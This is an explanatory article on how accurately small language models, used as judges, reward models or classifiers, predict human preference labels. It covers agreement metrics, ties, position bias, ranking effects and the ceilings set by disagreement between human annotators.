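# How reliably small language models predict human preference labels

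## What is a preference label, and how can a small model predict one?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred, or that the person called it a tie. The responses usually come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use these labels to train language models and to find out which of two models people like better. Because a careful label takes a person several minutes, developers also use language models to predict what a person would have chosen. Many would like to do this with a small model that runs on a single machine. Whether that works depends on the model, on what exactly people compared, and on whose choice the prediction should match.

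### One comparison, five labels

The ELOQUENT Lab, which organises public contests in evaluating language models, published an example for a contest on predicting preferences. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" Response A names Canberra in one sentence. Response B also names Canberra, then adds several paragraphs about where the city is, when and why it became the capital, who designed it, and which Australian cities have more people.

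An annotator (a person who labels data) compared the two responses on five criteria. The annotator chose A on relevance because B went well beyond the question, on naturalness because a direct question calls for a direct reply, and on truthfulness because B misstated the year Canberra became the capital. Safety was a tie because neither response contained anything offensive or dangerous. The annotator preferred A on overall quality.

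The guidelines put each criterion as a short question (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, 2025). There are five criteria: relevance (which response better follows the prompt and completes the request), naturalness (which is more human-like), truthfulness (which is more truthful), safety (which is less harmful) and overall quality (which is best). Annotators had to answer each question without regard to the others, because a response can be better on one criterion and worse on another. *Modeling human preference*, by Butenko, who led the annotation, gives the examples of a safe response that is hardly relevant because it avoids an upsetting topic, and an invented answer that reads naturally. In *PRIMEAPE*, the multilingual data set that grew out of the contest, the annotator preferred A on one criterion and B on another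 in about one comparison in ten, which a single label for overall quality would not show (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026).

A tie is a judgement that there is no difference worth recording. The contest had two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad", while *PRIMEAPE* has only one. The *PRIMEAPE* annotators also had a separate button for "I am not sure".

### Where labels come from and what they are for

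Fifteen trained annotators, all native English speakers, labelled the contest's data, and a team leader checked their work. According to Butenko, they first did five practice tasks and received feedback on each. A typical comparison took 10 to 15 minutes because annotators had to read two sometimes very long responses, check facts, and write two or three sentences defending their choice. Each annotator could do at most 30 comparisons a day, so that the tastes of those who worked most would not dominate the data.

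Larger collections rely on labelling companies, which recruit and pay the workers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used two, Scale AI and Translated, and had three to five people label each comparison independently. A third source is the public. On Arena, a website for comparing models, users write a prompt, see the outputs of two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. Nobody trains these voters, and researchers have to filter their votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which draws on Arena votes about generated websites, kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites, and removed every tie.

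Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs of answers for *WorldPM* from the question-and-answer forum StackExchange, treating the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one. These are preference labels only in a loose sense, because voters may not have compared the two answers with each other.

Developers mainly use preference labels to train reward models, which evaluate responses, usually by giving each a score. They can then adjust a chatbot so that its responses score higher, or have it write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Labels can also be used to rank models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses 140,000 human labels covering more than 1,200 pairs of models. Companies can also use labels to check a product before they release it. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized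 Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) compared candidate models for a customer-service assistant on 1,000 test cases, using a language model instead of a human annotator. The model judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Unlike a tie from a human annotator, such a tie means that the model was inconsistent.

Much of the interest in replacing human annotators comes from their cost. *PRIMEAPE* paid annotators $25 an hour on average, and a comparison took 12 minutes. That is $5 per comparison, or $1 for each of the five labels with its written reason, excluding the cost of review. The same project also used language models, most of them large, to predict the labels. It made 396,900 calls to them at an estimated total cost of $660, or about a sixth of a cent per call.

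### What counts as small

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values set during training. They have not agreed on how many parameters a small model can have. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (Shirali, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) reports published limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion, and *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) mentions limits of 3, 7 or even 24 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition, and the boundary will presumably move as devices improve.

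*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) sets the limit for small models that judge responses at 14 billion parameters, and from here on, "small" means up to about that size. The models in *SLMJury* start at 0.6 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the limit, so a finding about "small models" means little without their sizes.

One reason to use small models is that they are cheaper and faster to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. For a company that wants to label every conversation its product has, that difference can determine whether it does the labelling at all.

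Privacy is a second reason to use a small model. Prompts can contain customers' complaints or medical questions, and they leave the company's network when it sends them to a hosted model. A small model can run on the company's own hardware, but *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that logs, weak disk security and telemetry (usage data that software reports back to its maker) can still expose the text.

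Small models can also make results easier to reproduce. Providers of hosted models can change a version without notice, as Laddha and colleagues observe, or withdraw it, so someone who measured a hosted model's agreement with human labels in March may be using a different model in June. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a university's chatbot, notes that a local model is a fixed file whose behaviour the institution can verify. Large models with downloadable files offer the same benefit, but most institutions cannot run them. Even a fixed file gives the same label twice only if the user also switches off the random element in how the model picks its next word. Laddha and colleagues did so for most of their models but had to leave it on for those that always write out long reasoning first.

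### Three ways to predict a label

The simplest method is to prompt a language model to compare or score responses and state its verdict in text. A model used this way is called a judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pairwise judging, where the model picks the better of two texts, from pointwise judging of single texts and listwise judging of several. Predicting a preference label is naturally a pairwise task. A typical *PRIMEAPE* prompt contains the instruction, both responses, a brief explanation of each criterion, and a request for five lines, each giving a criterion followed by A, B or Tie. A program then extracts the verdicts.

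A judge needs no labels for training, its prompt can allow a tie as an answer, and adding a criterion only requires adding a line to the prompt. But its output is free text, so it may copy out "A/B/Tie" without choosing one, or contradict itself, which leaves the program with no label to extract.

A reward model works quite differently. In its usual form it processes the prompt with one response at a time and produces a number. Wang and colleagues describe the standard construction. The developer takes a language model, removes the last layer, which would normally produce the next word, and puts in a layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score. To get from two scores to a preference, developers use a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

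P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If the model gives response A a score of 1.8 and response B a score of 0.6, the difference is 1.2. Sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts about a 77% chance that a person prefers A. If the scores were equal, the chance would be 50%.

Training uses the same formula. For each human label, the developer computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalties. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the person chose A and 1.46 if the person chose B, so labels that contradict the current scores affect the adjustment most.

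The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same 77%, so a score of 1.8 can't be used on its own to judge whether a response is good. Training also does little to make scores comparable across prompts, because the two responses in a training pair always share a prompt.

The basic formula cannot predict a tie, because the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. A prediction of 50% means that half of all people would pick A and half would pick B, not that everybody sees no difference. A developer can call a tie whenever the scores are closer together than some margin, but needs examples that people labeled as ties to choose that margin well. Each score also covers only one criterion, so a developer needs five scores to predict five labels this way.

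The remaining method is a classifier that processes the prompt and both responses together and outputs a probability for each possible label. In *Predicting Human Preferences using a Multi-head BERT Classifier*, Andresen, Hyrve and Løvaas (2025) built one for the ELOQUENT contest from BERT, a language model with only 110 million parameters that represents text but doesn't generate it. They added five small output layers, one per criterion, each of which chooses among the contest's four labels. The classifier therefore learns ties in the same way as other labels, and its output is always a valid label.

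However, the classifier can apply only the criteria it was trained on, and adding a criterion requires new training data. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments). In the contest's development data, a prompt and its two responses average about 700 tokens, so in many comparisons the classifier could not process all of the text.

### What the prediction should match

In the Canberra example, the annotator marked response B down on truthfulness for giving 1908 as the year Canberra was selected. The Australian Parliament did choose the Yass-Canberra district in December 1908, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Seat of Government Act 1908*. The annotator may have been thinking of 1913, when the city was officially named, according to the National Capital Authority's *Canberra, the Seat of Government*. A model that answers "tie" on truthfulness is therefore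 counted as wrong because the annotator's label is "A", even though "tie" may well be more historically accurate.

The label often agrees with the facts. In another *PRIMEAPE* comparison, about the actor Chris Tucker's first film, the annotator looked up the answer, cited the source and preferred the response that was correct. But one person's label, the majority view of many people and the correct answer are different targets, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

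In *PRIMEAPE*, a single annotator labelled each comparison, and a colleague or the team leader reviewed the label. A prediction is "correct" if it matches the reviewed label. A vote on Arena is also one person's opinion.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* comes closer to a majority view. Its annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most with each other, averaged them and rounded the result. For training, they dropped comparisons on which even those three were far apart. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the comparisons on which people disagree, so matching the remaining labels is easier than matching the full range of human opinion.

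*SLMJury* mostly tests judges against correct answers. In these tests, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and labels the solution right or wrong. A program determines the correct label by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

The appropriate target depends on the criterion. Truthfulness has a correct answer, at least where someone can check the facts. Butenko calls overall quality "almost entirely subjective", with annotators left to decide for themselves what matters most. For overall quality, a model can only try to predict a particular person's choice or the majority's, and these can differ when people disagree. If seven readers in ten prefer response A, a model that correctly predicts the majority's choice will be wrong about the other three.

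## How is agreement with human labels measured?

Agreement can be measured by counting how often a model's label matches the human one. This works badly when people give nearly every pair the same label, as they often do for safety. In *PRIMEAPE*, 94.6% of safety labels are ties, so a model that always answered "tie" would score 94.6% without processing either response. Testers therefore use several measures, though each leaves out some information about agreement.

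### One hundred pairs and two judges

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of responses on safety. They call 95 pairs ties, prefer A in 3 and prefer B in 2. One judge, the constant judge, always answers "tie". Another, the active judge, compares the responses and gives these verdicts:

| | Judge: tie | Judge: A | Judge: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: tie | 85 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| People: A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
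| People: B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 7 | 6 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two labels match:

accuracy = matching labels / all pairs

The active judge matches on 85 + 2 + 1 = 88 pairs, so its accuracy is 88%. The constant judge gets 95%.

Precision and recall look at one label at a time. For the label A:

precision = pairs that both the judge and people label A / pairs that the judge labels A

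recall = pairs that both the judge and people label A / pairs that people label A

The active judge says A seven times and is right twice, so its precision for A is 0.29. It finds two of the three pairs that people labelled A, so its recall is 0.67. Either number is easy to raise alone. A judge that says A for every pair has perfect recall for A, and one that says A only in the most obvious case may have perfect precision. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

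F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the labels A, B and tie, so each label counts for a third of the result whether people used it 95 times or twice.

Cohen's kappa takes a different approach. It asks how much more often the two sides agree than they would if each gave out its labels at random, in the same proportions as before:

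kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

People say "tie" 95% of the time and the active judge says it 87% of the time, so by chance they would both say it on 0.95 × 0.87 of the pairs. Adding the corresponding products for A and B gives an expected agreement of 0.83. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83), or about 0.29. For the constant judge, expected agreement is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, which equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative kappa.

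| Measure | Constant judge | Active judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 88% |
| Precision, recall, F1 for tie | 0.95, 1.00, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.89, 0.93 |
| Precision, recall, F1 for A | none, 0, 0 | 0.29, 0.67, 0.40 |
| Precision, recall, F1 for B | none, 0, 0 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.29 |

The active judge is more useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who reviewed only the 13 pairs it marked as different would find 3 of the 5 differences that people saw, while the constant judge would help them find none. But if a developer used the active judge's labels without review, 12 would be wrong, compared with 5 for the constant judge, and 10 of those 12 would be preferences where people had none.

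A related measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the recalls. It is 0.33 for the constant judge and 0.69 for the active one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a judge that will compare how often models do something, such as break a policy. Suppose a judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses. A model that breaks the policy in 20% of its responses will appear to do so in 24%, and a model that does so in 10% will appear to do so in 17%. The measured gap is 7 points instead of 10 because the true gap is multiplied by 0.7, which is the 80% minus the 10%. This difference is called Youden's J, and ranking judges by balanced accuracy is the same as ranking them by J.

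### Is the model better than a constant answer?

The constant judge in the example is a majority-label baseline, which always gives the most common human label. Any report of accuracy should include this baseline's score. Mikhailov and colleagues found that it reached 66.0% accuracy on *PRIMEAPE*, averaged over languages and criteria. Only one of their twelve judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, with 68.8%. On macro-F1 the baseline scored 28.3 out of 100, and nine judges beat it. So most of the judges could tell the three labels apart to some degree, but they called ties much less often than people did, which lowered their accuracy. The baseline also has an advantage that no real predictor has, because it takes its label from the test data.

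The ELOQUENT contest used accuracy as its official measure, but when one label dominates, a model can score high on accuracy just by favouring that label. In the contest's 99 development comparisons, people had labelled 97% "both good" on safety. Andresen and colleagues' 110-million-parameter BERT classifier reached 96% on safety, while a prompted judge with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, had reached about 8%. For naturalness, the team had found no suitable training labels and had marked every training example A. The classifier answered A every time and scored 51.5%, the share of A labels. It did better than always choosing the most common label only on overall quality, with 57 correct answers against 56. The team noticed that their models kept drifting towards the majority-label scores, and suspected overfitting.

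### Kappa when one label dominates

A judge that always gives the same label has a kappa of zero, but kappa also depends on how common each label is, even if the judge's behaviour does not change. Suppose the active judge kept the same recall and pattern of errors for each label, but people called a third of the pairs ties, a third A and a third B. Its accuracy would fall from 88% to 69%, while its kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.53. It is therefore risky to compare a kappa for safety with one for overall quality, because the mix of labels may differ.

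When nearly all labels are the same, the agreement expected by chance is close to 1. Kappa is then one small number divided by another, so a few pairs can change it a lot. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for two sets of ratings that were identical on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than one point.

In response, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement with two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which covers legal document recommendation, argues for AC2, a relative of AC1. PABAK sets the agreement expected by chance to one divided by the number of labels, regardless of which labels people chose. AC1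 uses an estimate that is small when one label dominates.

These substitutes are steadier, but like accuracy, they rank the constant judge, whose verdict doesn't depend on the responses, above the active one. In the 100-pair example, PABAK is 0.93 for the constant judge and 0.82 for the active one, and AC1 is 0.95 and 0.87. Kappa gives the constant judge a score of zero, which is fair because its verdicts carry no information about any particular pair. Kappa therefore seems worth keeping for preference labels, preferably alongside the full table of counts.

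### Ties and unreadable verdicts

The active judge's accuracy can be 88%, 60% or 100%, depending on how the tester handles ties. It is 88% if the tester treats a tie as a label like any other. If the tester drops the 95 pairs that people called ties, the judge is right on three of the remaining five, or 60%. If the tester also drops the pairs that the judge called ties, only those three remain, and the accuracy is 100%.

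Studies handle ties in different ways. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer, and kept ties as a label because having no preference is a real opinion. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) report one judge's agreement with and without ties. They had GPT-5-mini compare responses for helpfulness and asked one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to label about 100 of the same pairs. With ties included, kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. On pairs that neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, the two picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. Most of the disagreement is therefore about where a tie begins. Yoon, Park and Ritter conclude that all of it is, but the judge and the speaker still picked opposite winners on 7 to 12% of the pairs that neither called a tie.

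Comparing percentage agreement with kappa can mislead if the two measures treat ties differently. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with expert labels. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, agreed with the experts 81% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.41. They attribute such gaps to agreement by chance. However, their percentage leaves out the pairs that experts called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. With three equally common labels, 81% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72, so chance can explain only a small part of the gap. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the same model had 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.62, close to the 0.66 expected with two equally common labels.

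It also helps to compare how often the model and people call a tie. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of judging speech, hints based on human labels reduced the average gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's tie rates and people's from 35 to 25 percentage points on the test set. Macro-F1 on the separate criteria rose from 42.3 to 48.5. Accuracy on overall quality showed no detectable change (71.3% to 69.9%), so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the improvement.

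The valid-verdict rate shows how often a judge gives a usable verdict at all:

valid-verdict rate = verdicts that a program can recover / verdicts requested

The rate depends on how strictly the program reads outputs. Mikhailov and colleagues count "A/B/Tie: B" as a verdict for B. They reject outputs that make no choice, contradict themselves, or exceed 10,000 characters, and they never guess a verdict from the surrounding prose. On average, 77% of outputs followed the requested format exactly, but the program recovered 90.5% of the verdicts.

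The treatment of invalid verdicts can change a score greatly. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave a valid verdict 62.7% of the time and matched the human label on 25.7% of all requests. Excluding its invalid verdicts would have raised its accuracy to roughly 41%. Counting them as errors is better for anyone who needs a label for every pair. The researchers' kappa values, however, cover only comparisons with valid verdicts on both sides, so a judge that often fails to answer can look better on kappa than on macro-F1.

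### How much a small test can show

A test on a limited number of pairs gives only an estimate of how the model would do on others like them. For accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of pairs)

With 99 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The BERT classifier's 57.6% accuracy on overall quality is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 48% to 67%. It got only one more answer right than always choosing the most common label would, which is too small a difference to show that it predicts better. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 pairs.

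Even that assumes the pairs are independent, and often they aren't. *PRIMEAPE* takes five responses to each prompt and forms up to ten pairs from them, so one odd prompt can affect ten labels. Mikhailov and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw prompts at random from their data, with repeats, and recompute the result, doing this 1,000 times to see how much it varies. Because they draw whole prompts, pairs from the same prompt stay together.

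Macro-F1 can be much less certain than accuracy, so a macro-F1 for safety from a hundred comparisons is very weak evidence of agreement. In the 100-pair example, the score for B depends on two pairs. If the active judge had called its one correct B a tie, its accuracy would have dropped only from 88% to 87%, but its macro-F1 would have dropped from 0.53 to 0.44.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs requires a different calculation. Ai and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where exactly one judge is right, because the other pairs don't show which judge is more accurate. Of the 13 such pairs in the example, the constant judge is right on 10 and the active judge on 3. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so a 7-point lead on 100 pairs is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

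### When the model gives a probability

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a judge that, like a reward model, gives a probability instead of only naming a winner. The target is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer one response. If seven in ten annotators prefer A, the ideal answer is 70%. An answer of 99% would get the same accuracy score, because both answers name A as the winner.

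Log loss can. It is the average of the penalty that developers use to train reward models:

log loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the label the person chose)

If seven people in ten choose A from a pair, a model that gives A a probability of 70% has an expected log loss of 0.61. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 99% gives 1.39, because log loss heavily penalizes a 99% prediction for each of the three people who choose B. The expected loss is always lowest when the prediction equals the true share, so exaggerating the probability increases it.

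Since people disagree, even a perfect model has a log loss above zero. *DIAL* (2026) therefore reports excess log loss, which is a model's log loss minus that of a reference model fitted to the test labels.

A model is well calibrated if, across pairs where it gives A a 70% chance, people choose A about 70% of the time. To check this, testers sort predictions into bins, such as 60 to 70%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with what people chose. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports an average error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, across eight judges. Instead of using the judges' own probabilities, the researchers converted score differences into probabilities with a formula fitted to human choices, leaving out human ties.

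Probabilities taken directly from a judge can be much worse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the probabilities a judge states when asked with those it assigns to producing the token "A", using 490 pairs. The average gap between probability and actual win rate across bins was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Where the token probabilities averaged 3%, A won 31% of the time. Stated probabilities were still unreliable in places. Where they averaged 69%, A won only 46% of the time.

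A model can be well calibrated without being informative. In the 100-pair example, a predictor could give every pair a 95% chance of a tie, 3% of A and 2% of B. It would be perfectly calibrated because these percentages match the overall label frequencies, but its predictions would not distinguish one pair from another. Its log loss is 0.23, so a useful model needs a lower one.

### Showing each pair in both orders

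A judge's verdict should depend on the responses, not their order. The standard test is to show the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Ai and colleagues define the swap error as the share of pairs that fail this test. To pass, a verdict of A must become B, a verdict of B must become A, and a tie must stay a tie. Even the most consistent of their eight large judges failed on 24% of pairs.

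A judge can have a high swap error without favouring either position. Mikhailov and colleagues also compute a position score, which counts +1 when the judge picks the response shown first, −1 when it picks the one shown second, and 0 for a tie. Qwen3-32B kept only 68% of its verdicts after the swap, but its changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so its average score was −0.01. Repeating the same question in the same order does not reveal position bias. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, although it had the strongest position bias of their 21 judges.

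When the two verdicts conflict, the tester can record a tie, as in the customer-service test. Han and Kim (2026) did this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, which tested five judges on 4,000 Arena votes between nine chatbots. They used only votes that named a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement with the voter. Between 12 and 22% of the judges' final labels were ties, which is one reason their median kappa was only 0.22.

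### Right ranking, wrong labels

Han and Kim also used the labels to rank the nine chatbots. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of chatbot pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had low kappas with the voters, 0.27 and 0.30, but each produced a ranking with a tau of 0.89, with 34 of the 36 chatbot pairs in the same order as in the voters' ranking.

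A judge can rank two systems correctly even if it mislabels many pairs, because errors can cancel in an average. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60 of 100 pairs, and a judge gets 70% of the pairs right whichever system people prefer. It picks X in 42 of the 60 pairs where people prefer X and in 12 of the 40 where they prefer Y. X still wins 54 to 46, although 30 of the labels are wrong.

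Another judge might get 85 of the 100 pairs right but make all 15 errors in favour of Y, perhaps because Y writes longer responses. X would then win only 45 pairs instead of 60, reversing the ranking, even though this judge is more accurate than the previous one. Testing more pairs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

A judge can settle a ranking with fewer verdicts than human voters need. If six people in ten prefer X's response in every pair of responses, a judge that always picks X matches only 60% of single votes but ranks X first almost immediately. This may partly explain Han and Kim's results. On the 23 chatbot pairs where voters had a clear favourite, Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to identify the favourite reliably in 22 pairs, while human voting needed 50 or more votes in eight. But the result depended heavily on the judge. GPT-6 Luna,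 which had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, never settled on the voters' favourite in 16 of the 23 pairs.

How much a judge's errors distort a ranking also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. Those that erred mainly on pairs of very unequal quality produced much worse rankings than those whose errors were evenly spread. This is because the Bradley–Terry penalties for the two possible outcomes of a comparison differ by the same amount as the two items' scores, so a wrong verdict hardly matters to the ranking when the scores are nearly equal.

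In one test, six judges ranked 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, with teachers' choices as the standard. Gemma-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, gave the same verdict after the two texts swapped places in only 22% of pairs. The figure was 9% for the pairs closest in difficulty and 46% for those furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B's ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers', about the same as for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts. Gemma-3-12B, with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.83, so inconsistency on close pairs did make the ranking less accurate. The texts varied widely in difficulty, and a judge like Gemma-3-4B would presumably do worse at ranking chatbots that are nearly equal.

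Similar accuracy can also hide a difference in rankings. In *LLMAdBench*, the eight large judges matched 46 to 50% of human labels when the advertisement was not marked as sponsored. In that condition, people liked the advertisement best late in the answer but before the end, while seven of the eight judges preferred it at the very end. Ai and colleagues could see this only by adding up the choices for each position. Conversely, a ranking test would have missed the individual labels that Haiku and Flash-Lite got wrong. Those errors may be acceptable to someone choosing between two chatbots, but not to someone who needs to know which response a particular customer preferred.

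## How often do people agree with each other?

When two people compare the same responses and both pick a winner, they typically pick the same one in 60 to 80% of pairs. They agree less often if a tie counts as a separate label. This disagreement limits how accurately a model can predict one person's labels.

### Ties, criteria and annotators

MT-Bench, which Norman and colleagues used to test judges, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and answers from six chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, had 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, choose the better answer overall or call a tie. *VisionArena* (2024) collects votes from a website's users on chatbots' answers to questions about images. Three doctoral students labelled the same 100 pairs of answers, so their choices could be compared with each other's and with those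 of the site's users.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question: two labellers | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: two labellers | 67% | 82% |
| VisionArena: two experts | 59% | 77% |
| VisionArena: a user and an expert | 56% | 72% |

Dropping ties raises agreement by 15 to 18 points. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because people who answered at random would agree on a third of pairs with three labels and on half with two. But people also disagree about when a difference is too small to matter. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator chose a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had already excluded a sixth annotator who agreed less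 with the rest.

People can still disagree often after weak preferences are removed. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers which response was more helpful and honest or, in a separate data set, more harmful. Even after Anthropic removed comparisons with the weakest level of preference, its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of labels in a check of about 320 comparisons.

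Screening annotators does not guarantee that they will agree. OpenAI screened the labellers who produced the training data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Agreement also depends on the criterion, though not always in the same direction. The student annotators of *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, agreed on 70% of pairs for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed slightly less on safety (66.5%) than on helpfulness (69.0%). When they gave a single overall preference, agreement fell to 61.7%, presumably because each person had to decide how much safety should count against helpfulness.

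Written standards may help people agree. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), whose annotators follow a rubric for legal answers, reports about 80% agreement in a blind check of about 67 pairs.

Agreement also looks high when one of the two models is much better. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), two graduate students judged 160 pairs without knowing which model had written which response, and checked facts online. They agreed on 89.8% of pairs comparing GPT-4-Turbo with the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and on 79.4% of pairs comparing it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both students preferred GPT-4-Turbo in more than 80% of pairs. Those win rates alone would produce agreement on about 79% of the Llama-2-13B pairs and 76% of the GPT-3.5-Turbo pairs. The students therefore hardly agreed on which of the GPT-3.5-Turbo pairs were exceptions to their usual preference for GPT-4-Turbo.

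### How filtering raises the figure

Some of the highest published agreement figures come from labels that researchers had already cleaned. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge most pairs of responses on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, so nobody could rate a pair as a tie. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so −3 against 3 counts far more than −1 against 1.

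Kappa was 0.489 before filtering. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. This removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with more than 6,400 annotators, reports 0.890 after similar filtering.

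These filtered values are a poor measure of how often people agree. When a pair has five answers, at least three are on the same side of zero and so within two points of each other. The pair therefore always passes the second filter, however much people disagree. Even random answers would look consistent after filtering. If three people picked from the six options at random and researchers kept only the pairs with answers within two points, about 28% of pairs would remain, with a kappa of about 0.8.

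The raw values are much lower. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for the individual labels in MultiPref, where four people compare each pair of responses, and 0.389 for those in HelpSteer2, where people rate each response separately and the preference is the difference between the ratings.

### The highest accuracy a model can reach

Suppose people choose between two responses, and on every pair each person departs from the majority's choice with the same probability e. Two people agree if both follow the majority or both depart from it:

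agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

A model that knows nothing about a particular person does best by always choosing what the majority prefers, which matches that person's choice with probability 1 − e. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports human-human agreement of 0.646 on MT-Bench. Solving the equation gives an e of about 0.23, so the ceiling on such a model's agreement with one person is about 0.77.

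Disagreement may instead be concentrated in some pairs. Suppose everyone agrees on the clear pairs and people split evenly on the rest. Two people then agree on half of the evenly split pairs, so an agreement of 0.646 means that about 70.8% of pairs are evenly split. A model also matches half of the labels on those pairs, whatever it answers. Its ceiling is therefore 1 − 0.708/2, or about 0.646, the same as the agreement between two people.

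These two cases are the extremes, and any other spread of disagreement gives a ceiling between them:

| Agreement between two people | Ceiling if all disagreement is on coin-flip pairs | Ceiling if disagreement is equal on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

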